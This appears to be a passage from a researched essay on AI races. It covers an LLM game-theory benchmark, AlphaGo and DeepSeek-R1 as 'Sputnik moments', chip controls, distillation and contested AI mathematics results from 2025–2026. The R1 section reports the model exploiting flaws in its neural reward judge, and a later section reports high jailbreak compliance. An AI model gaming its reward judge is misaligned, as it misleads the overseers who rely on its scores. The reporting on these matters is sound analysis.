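*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. It used 1,535 short scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a public catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of one of six standard games. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves. They reached the outcome that was best for both sides together 61% of the time overall, 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas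 and 57% of the time in stag hunts.

Several models cooperated more often in prisoner's dilemmas than in stag hunts, even though stag hunts give them more incentive to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas but only 70% of stag hunts, and GPT-5.2 in 59% and 31%. Wording also had a large effect. When given only the payoffs, without the story, most models defected in nearly every prisoner's dilemma. Some models' restraint therefore seems to depend on how a situation is described, which makes it a poor guide to how they would act if the same situation were described more abstractly.

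The researchers also added remedies to the scenarios by describing them in the instructions. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides worked best, raising the share of good outcomes from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. The mediator result doesn't show how rivals could find a mediator they trust, because the model had to accept that the mediator was trustworthy.

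In the game of chicken, each side does best if it presses on while the other gives way, and worst if both press on and collide. Contracts raised the collision rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%, because models that predicted the other side would give way often pressed on. An AI race could have this structure if racing alone were the best outcome for a developer and a race between two reckless developers were the worst. Evidence that a rival was slowing down would then be a reason to speed up, whereas in a stag hunt it would encourage restraint.

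## AlphaGo in 2016 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025: two results called Sputnik moments

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States responded within a year by creating NASA and spending more on science teaching. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, attributes this reaction to Americans discovering at the same time that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it.

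Commentators have since applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to two AI results. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the best human players of the board game Go, and China supposedly responded with a national AI plan. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and alarmed American investors and officials. If AI results lead rivals to do more than they had planned, these two cases should show it.

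### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind made the search manageable with one neural network that proposes moves and another that evaluates positions.

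The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then played against its own earlier versions, and training shifted it towards the moves that won. The copy eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games.

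The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on the human games, the network memorised their results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same winner. DeepMind fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

A tree search combines the networks. The program plays forward in simulation many times, each time choosing the move with the highest value of

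*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *P* is the move's probability from the policy network, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. A favoured move with *P* = 0.4 that the search has tried 19 times gets a bonus of 0.02, while an unlikely move with *P* = 0.1 that it has tried once gets 0.05. The search therefore tries the unlikely move next unless the favoured move's average result is more than 0.03 higher.

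When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. It then updates *Q* for every move leading to that position. When the search ends, it plays the move it has tried most often. The network that imitated humans was better at proposing moves than the stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

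Go is a pure planning problem, and a program can check the score. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. In May 2017 a later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, 3–0. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that Beijing blocked live coverage of its champion's defeat.

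### Did the matches produce China's 2017 plan?

China's cabinet, the State Council, completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | China's intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
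| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites an estimate of 15 billion yuan for the core industry's output in 2017, so the first target required tenfold growth in three years.

Ding traces the Sputnik comparison to two professors who had advised the government on the plan and spoke to the New York Times. Quartz covered the same interview but reported more mildly that the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Four days after the plan's release, Clark (2017) was already calling AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment in his newsletter *Import AI*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later noted in his book *AI Superpowers* that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game.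 This repetition adds little evidence, since much of it goes back to the same two anonymous professors, who were well placed to know but also advocated the programme they were describing.

The dates, mostly from Ding, allow a better test.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2006 | The State Council's 15-year science plan sets up 16 large "megaprojects" |
| 2015 | China adopts Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, two industrial policies |
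| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 new megaprojects, none of them for AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI to the megaprojects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases the AI plan |

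Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have caused China's AI initiative. On 27 May 2017, the day of his last game, Mozur and Markoff (2017) reported in the New York Times article *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* that China was already "readying a new multibillion-dollar initiative" for AI, citing two professors who had consulted on it (quoted on Slashdot).

Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible cause, but China had started before that too. The May 2016 plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, appeared ten weeks after the match, but its stated purpose is to carry out the 2015 Internet Plus policy. It aims for international parity by 2018, deals mostly with products such as smart homes, cars and wearable devices, and never mentions Go. China's large technology firms had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to *From Riding a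 Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018).

The July 2016 list of megaprojects came four months after the match and did not include AI, which is harder to reconcile with an immediate change of mind among China's leaders. Officials may have settled the list before March, or the shock may have taken time to reach the leadership. China added AI to the list in February 2017 by Ding's account, or in July 2017 according to Kania's (2018) testimony to Congress. The addition came from a Chinese Academy of Engineering proposal called Artificial Intelligence 2.0. Engineers arguing for it cited AlphaGo, but they gave more weight to the spread of sensors, mobile devices and data, and to demand from Chinese industry and cities.

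The American reports fall in this gap. Ding notes that Chinese searches for AI jumped when the first one came out, although the year's biggest jump followed AlphaGo's victory. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) presents the Chinese plan as an imitation of the American reports. That reading fits the State Council's own explanation that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy and that China had to seize the initiative. The same passage also gives domestic reasons, including slower growth, an ageing population and social stability, but doesn't mention Go or Google.

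*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes much of the drive for the plan to China's science ministry, which was losing influence and stood to run the new programme. Creemers compares the plan to a list for Santa, full of wishes with little on how to achieve them. But Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, concludes that Xi Jinping and other leaders really do consider AI critical to military and economic power.

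AlphaGo probably raised the profile of China's national AI plan, and perhaps its ambitions, but China would very likely have had such a plan by about 2017 anyway. The match's clearest direct effect was on the armed forces, whose strategists held a workshop on it in April 2016. If any part of this was an arms race in the strict sense, the better evidence is that one government copied another's strategy. There is no sign that the match reduced safety effort, and the plan called for China to have initial AI laws and a capacity for security assessment by 2025.

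Americans made the most use of the Sputnik story. Clark contrasted China's plan with cuts to American science funding. The essay from the Council on Foreign Relations cited China's supposed awakening as a reason for a surge in American funding.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The World Economic Forum (2025) presents DeepSeek's models as a product of the policy that began in 2017. That policy may have helped by training researchers and encouraging investment, but a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's method drew more on published research than on government work.

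Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the company's general language model, V3, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. They gave it no human examples of reasoning, only questions with checkable answers. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all.
2. A program scores each answer with a verifiable reward, as described earlier. A second reward of equal weight checks that the model has put its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
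3. The program compares each score *r* with the other scores for the same question, using (*r* − mean)/standard deviation. The researchers call the result the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one step.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. The method therefore needs questions that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes answer correctly.

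Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Its answers also grew much longer, and it went back over its own reasoning more often, although nobody had directly trained it to do so.

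R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the public model, R1, the researchers first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples. This made it better at following instructions but left it at 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. More reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised the score to 74.0%. They then trained on a larger set of selected answers, about 800,000 according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and finished with a last round of reinforcement learning. R1 ended at 79.8%, ahead of R1-Zero by less than one question on the 30-question exam.

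AlphaGo searches a tree of possible moves, while R1 writes a single line of reasoning and can abandon an approach halfway through. But both systems improved by trial and error, and both depend on a program being able to score the results. When Guo and colleagues used another neural network to judge answers to general questions, R1 began to exploit flaws in the judge if training went on too long, so they confined this reward to the final 400 steps. R1 was also only slightly better than V3 at software engineering, where each test takes too long to run for training on this scale.

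### Why the recipe spread

Unlike OpenAI with o1, DeepSeek published its reward rules, its formulas and many of its settings. It also released R1's trained parameters and several smaller models trained on R1's outputs. A rival no longer had to spend months finding an approach that worked. According to Guo and colleagues, it still needed hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Many universities and companies already had the first two.

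Others took up the recipe within months. The bibliography of *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (June 2025) lists an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning and several projects to shorten or control a model's reasoning. The list shows that researchers were interested, but it is little evidence of how well their models worked. A group copying the recipe also needed a strong model to start from. R1 started from V3, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a great deal of mathematics and code. But DeepSeek had released V3 too, so a newcomer could skip the expense of training such a model.

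No agreement among developers to keep quiet would have prevented this unless DeepSeek had joined it.

### What R1 changed in the United States

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17% in a day. The fall cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion, a one-day record for any American company at the time. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Investors feared that good models would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. This was close to the opposite of an arms-race reaction, since the sellers were betting that spending would fall.

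Politicians and venture capitalists took it differently. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump said it should be a wake-up call for American industry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it, in which case demand for chips would hold up.

Companies had planned big AI budgets before R1's release. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1's release, which was far too soon for R1 to have caused it.

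There is better evidence that R1 affected products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". But OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out at the end of January, roughly when Altman had promised it before R1 appeared. His change of mind on openness is stronger evidence. Shortly after R1 he said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history in keeping its models closed, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Competition from Meta's open models may have contributed, but R1 seems to have changed what OpenAI did.

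The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is a much weaker case. Trump had ordered it on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, and had given his staff 180 days to produce it. On the day R1 came out, he had revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as he had promised during the campaign. American deregulation was therefore under way before anyone in Washington had reason to worry about R1.

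R1 may still have influenced the plan's contents. The administration encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also called for research into how models work and how to control them, so the plan doesn't treat safety purely as an obstacle.

Companies often cited R1 in policy arguments. In a March 2025 submission to the White House on its coming AI plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing. It asked the government to shield developers from state AI laws and to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted material. Neither request follows from DeepSeek's success, which came from a better training method and open publication. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited R1 to argue for tighter controls on chips.

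R1's effect on safety effort is harder to establish. Nobody has shown that an American developer cut its testing because of R1. DeepSeek's own researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and better when combined with a separate risk control system. People who download the parameters can run R1 without that system or train its safeguards away. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. The centre works for a government that wants American models to win, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but the test results don't establish whether haste was the cause.

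### Did chip controls slow China or spur it?

Export controls were the only rules already in force that might have stopped R1. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, with slower connections between chips, to stay within the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. The United States extended the ban to the H800 in October 2023, but Chinese firms had already bought theirs. R1 is therefore weak evidence against the stricter rule, which hadn't yet had time to constrain Chinese firms.

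American policy then reversed more than once. Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration required licences for it in April 2025, which halted sales, and agreed to let them resume in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue, while Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the new policy into its rules, with licences decided case by case. These terms are difficult to reconcile with the claim that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic, because a government that believed this would be unlikely to sell China chips that could help it take the lead in return for a share of the revenue.

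DeepSeek itself has given some of the best evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its researchers said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models partly because they had trained it with less computing power.

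Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls failed because they pushed China to build its own chips. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips to China, and part of China's effort to build its own began before the controls. Ding describes a national semiconductor policy from June 2014 and a chip fund that had raised more than $20 billion by early 2018. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build an AI chip 20 times better than one of Nvidia's. But the controls did give Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise have rejected as inferior.

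Both effects can happen, but at different times. A Chinese developer that can't buy enough chips trains smaller models this year, but a Chinese chipmaker with captive customers may be a stronger competitor in ten years. Controls therefore make the most sense to people who expect the decisive period of AI development to come soon, and much less sense to those who expect a long contest.

### Arguments over distillation

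Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It can be legitimate, as when DeepSeek used R1 to train its own smaller models. American companies object when a rival distills their models in breach of their terms of use, because this saves the rival much of the cost of the original research.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, repeated the accusation. Guo and colleagues concede that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they didn't add such material deliberately. Their account doesn't settle the dispute, since only DeepSeek knows everything in its training data. But copying is a poor explanation for the jump on AIME. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was little of it to copy, and the later replications show that rewarding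 correct answers works.

The accusations had grown more specific by February 2026, when Anthropic reported the campaign of fraudulent accounts described earlier and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, and MiniMax for about 13 million. Anthropic argued that the episode strengthened the case for chip controls, because distilling on that scale also takes advanced chips. That argument is reasonable but incomplete. A developer can block accounts and check its customers without any export rule, and the same evidence shows that a hardware ban does little to stop a method or a model's behaviour from spreading.

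### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that the best open-weight models from any country lagged the frontier by an average of about three months. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because many of the best open-weight models were Chinese by then. Both averages also predate the big releases of 2026.

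Such estimates compare public models on benchmarks, so they understate the gap if American companies keep stronger models in-house or if Chinese developers tune their models to the tests. A seven-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. At METR's older pace, a developer seven months behind has models that can handle tasks half as long as the leader's, but if task length grows tenfold a year, they can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

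Americans can use a lag of this size to argue for going faster, because China is only months behind, or for slowing down, because there are months to spare. DeepSeek's example suggests that those who want to slow down should be careful about how they use that time, because the lead would shrink much faster during a pause if the leader kept publishing its methods or selling access to its best models.

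## The contest over mathematical results, 2025–2026

From mid-2025, AI developers released mathematical results so often that one can sometimes tell to the day what each knew about its rivals when it acted. This makes it easier to separate reactions to a rival's result from plans that were already under way, which is hard to do with AlphaGo and R1.

### From the Olympiad to research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems for school students. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had graded its answers, according to a forum thread started by Jiang (2025), *openai claiming gold medal results*. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, which the Olympiad's own markers had awarded.

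DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said Google had waited because the organisers wanted independent experts to check the results and the students to celebrate first. OpenAI answered that an organiser had asked it only to wait for the closing ceremony, which it did. A DeepMind researcher objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking scheme, since losing one point would have moved OpenAI from gold to silver.

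Both models had taken the contest before either company announced its result, so neither score was a response to the other. The companies were competing over the announcement. The timeline of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists medals that month for two other companies, a gold for the start-up Harmonic and a silver for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that it said also reached gold standard.

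In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing" and that OpenAI's researchers withdrew the claim.

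By the following summer the models were solving problems that really were open. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. At the end of the month OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a few days after Anthropic had released some cryptographic findings. The programmer Willison (2026) called this "OpenAI's turn to flex" in a blog post with the same title. OpenAI was already testing its models on open problems during development, so Anthropic's release could more easily have affected the timing of the announcement than the work itself.

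OpenAI said no one had made progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### A false rumour and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = ν∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

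where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by density), ν its viscosity and *f* any outside force. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each worth $1 million.

The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats at regular intervals (B). Under C and D, some combination of a smooth force and a smooth starting flow leads to a breakdown, either in infinite space (C) or in repeating space (D).

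Anyone can write down a flow that speeds up without limit and use the equation to calculate the force it needs. Usually that force becomes rough or infinite, which the rules forbid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had come closer by building flows from infinitely many layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. The terms of the equation grow without limit but cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth. This proves C and D but doesn't answer the better-known question of whether a fluid with no outside force stays smooth.

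OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and used its coding tool, Codex, to combine the best ideas from different groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Executives told reporters that the whole effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic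 math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI itself gave a rival's supposed result as one reason for starting, and it committed a great deal of computing power within days. Neither of the Sputnik cases contains evidence this direct. The other reason OpenAI gave was the new model's performance, so it would probably have tried these problems eventually. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge, has also said OpenAI already had a team on Navier–Stokes. The rumour most likely affected when OpenAI began its major effort and how much computing power it used.

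The rumour was also wrong. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars trying to match a Navier–Stokes result that nobody had. It later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force.

The pair then rushed to publish after word of their progress reached OpenAI, though they had planned to spend longer making their machine-generated proofs readable. They posted their results shortly before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI announced its own. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers could "only be described as AI slop". More than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians criticising OpenAI for announcing its result without taking time for a proper write-up or citations, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

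The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI first said this was unlikely but that it couldn't rule out some influence from anonymised data. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, according to Awan (2026), *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*. Outsiders can't check that assurance as they can the proof, which is awkward for OpenAI because it wants scientists to bring it their unpublished work.

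### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation.

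A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. It said an internal audit had found the problems.

The Indian Express reported that 300 of the 719 remaining results, about 42%, had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the figure at about 42% in late November, so OpenAI seems to have made little progress on the further formal proofs it had promised. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory.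 He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

OpenAI could have released the formally checked results first and the rest as it checked them, as Alex Townsend of Cornell University said it should have. No known outside deadline prevented this.

A week earlier, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that developers publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid using them as marketing. OpenAI disclosed the computing power and the number of problems attempted. It didn't disclose the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of mathematics the model is bad at.

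OpenAI changed its approach for its next three results, announced on 26 October, by bringing in outside scientists to examine two of them. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method of solving certain logic puzzles must be. Three specialists, including two who had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to coordinate the checking. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately at their request.

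The other concerned Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics and the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, but gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists. They released it about a month later, after complaints about the secrecy. This was at least as bad for verification as the October flood of manuscripts, because the public could not examine the argument during that month.

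### What a Lean check establishes

In Lean, a theorem is a *type*, roughly as "whole number" is a type of data in ordinary programming, and a proof is a program that produces something of that type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks this using only basic rules of logic and a few axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the formal statement follows from those axioms. This holds whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however long it is.

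Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and differences are easy to miss. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result must also be a natural number, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore certify that *a* − *b* is never negative. A reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would think that Lean had proved something false.

A proof can also use an extra axiom, or contain an unfinished step that Lean accepts with only a warning. Both problems are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses and unfinished steps appear in that list.

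According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says the mismatch between its Navier–Stokes code and paper may have arisen because its models found two proofs. If so, the Lean check still supports the theorem, but it doesn't verify the argument that mathematicians are trying to learn from the paper.

The dispute over Yang–Mills is about whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In its reviews, the committee mostly checks that the Lean statements match the manuscript's claims in English. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026), a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of hype in physics, rejects some people's claim that the results solve half of the Millennium problem. He also says that a construction OpenAI described as completing the Standard Model of particle physics doesn't even include the Higgs field, and he calls the release a publicity stunt. His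 criticism doesn't depend on there being a mistake in the Lean code.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website in which he said that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it is probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers, which the hypothesis says all have a real part of ½. Alpöge says the method also proves a generalised version that covers many related functions.

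He published about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no human-readable proof. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He says that he steered the research and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he doesn't yet understand the whole argument.

A day later, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. They said they had "full confidence" in it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland ran his own checks, described in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The table combines the two efforts.

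| What could have been wrong | How they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers | All accepted the proof |
| The theorem isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Comparison with the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library | It matches |
| The proof assumes something unproved | A list of every axiom it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
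| The code tampers with the checker | Checking an exported copy that can't run any code | Accepted |

The match with Mathlib matters because the library's definition is older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument. Nobody can read the proof, but a specialist can read the definition in minutes. It is only a few lines long, although it depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

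Using several checkers protects against bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a mistake in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The result is now very unlikely to be false.

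The Clay Institute hasn't awarded its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If nobody understands a formal proof, it may be unclear whether it meets the last requirement.

It is less clear whether Alpöge was responding to OpenAI. He says the work began in earnest on 6 October, the day OpenAI released its manuscripts. One of these claimed a weaker form of the hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The timing suggests a reaction but does not establish one, because Anthropic was already interested in the problem. In August, it had published its own result about the zeta function after asking Claude to tackle the full problem.

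### A Chinese alliance for mathematics and AI

On 11 October, five days after OpenAI released its manuscripts, eight institutions launched the Yau Laboratory Alliance for Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They hope to build a network of more than 1,000 scientists to develop AI models for mathematics, translate proofs into formal code and generate new conjectures. The alliance is named after Shing-Tung Yau, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Yau said at a launch event that China was falling behind the United States in using AI for frontier science, the Indian Express reported, citing the South China Morning Post.

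Yau, a leading figure, openly acknowledged that the rival was ahead, which is the kind of evidence missing from much of the AlphaGo story. His remark doesn't show that American results changed anyone's plans, though. Eight institutions are unlikely to have organised an alliance in five days, or even in the 33 days since the Navier–Stokes announcement. Yau has also spent decades building up mathematics in China, and telling an audience that the country is behind is a good way to win support for that work.

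Tsinghua is a state university, so public money supports the alliance at least indirectly. The Indian Express account doesn't mention a government order, a state programme or a dedicated budget. On this evidence, the alliance is a project by Chinese scientists who believe they are losing ground, rather than a decision by the Chinese state to race.

### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, argued in a lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long run. He compared open problems to lighthouses that help mathematicians explore, and said failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final answer. If a machine reaches the answer too quickly, he argued, people may never develop the ideas they would have found along the way. He also worries that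 young mathematicians may lose years of work when a model solves their problem first. Tao told Bumiller of the New York Times, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, that he was now doing very little mathematics himself.

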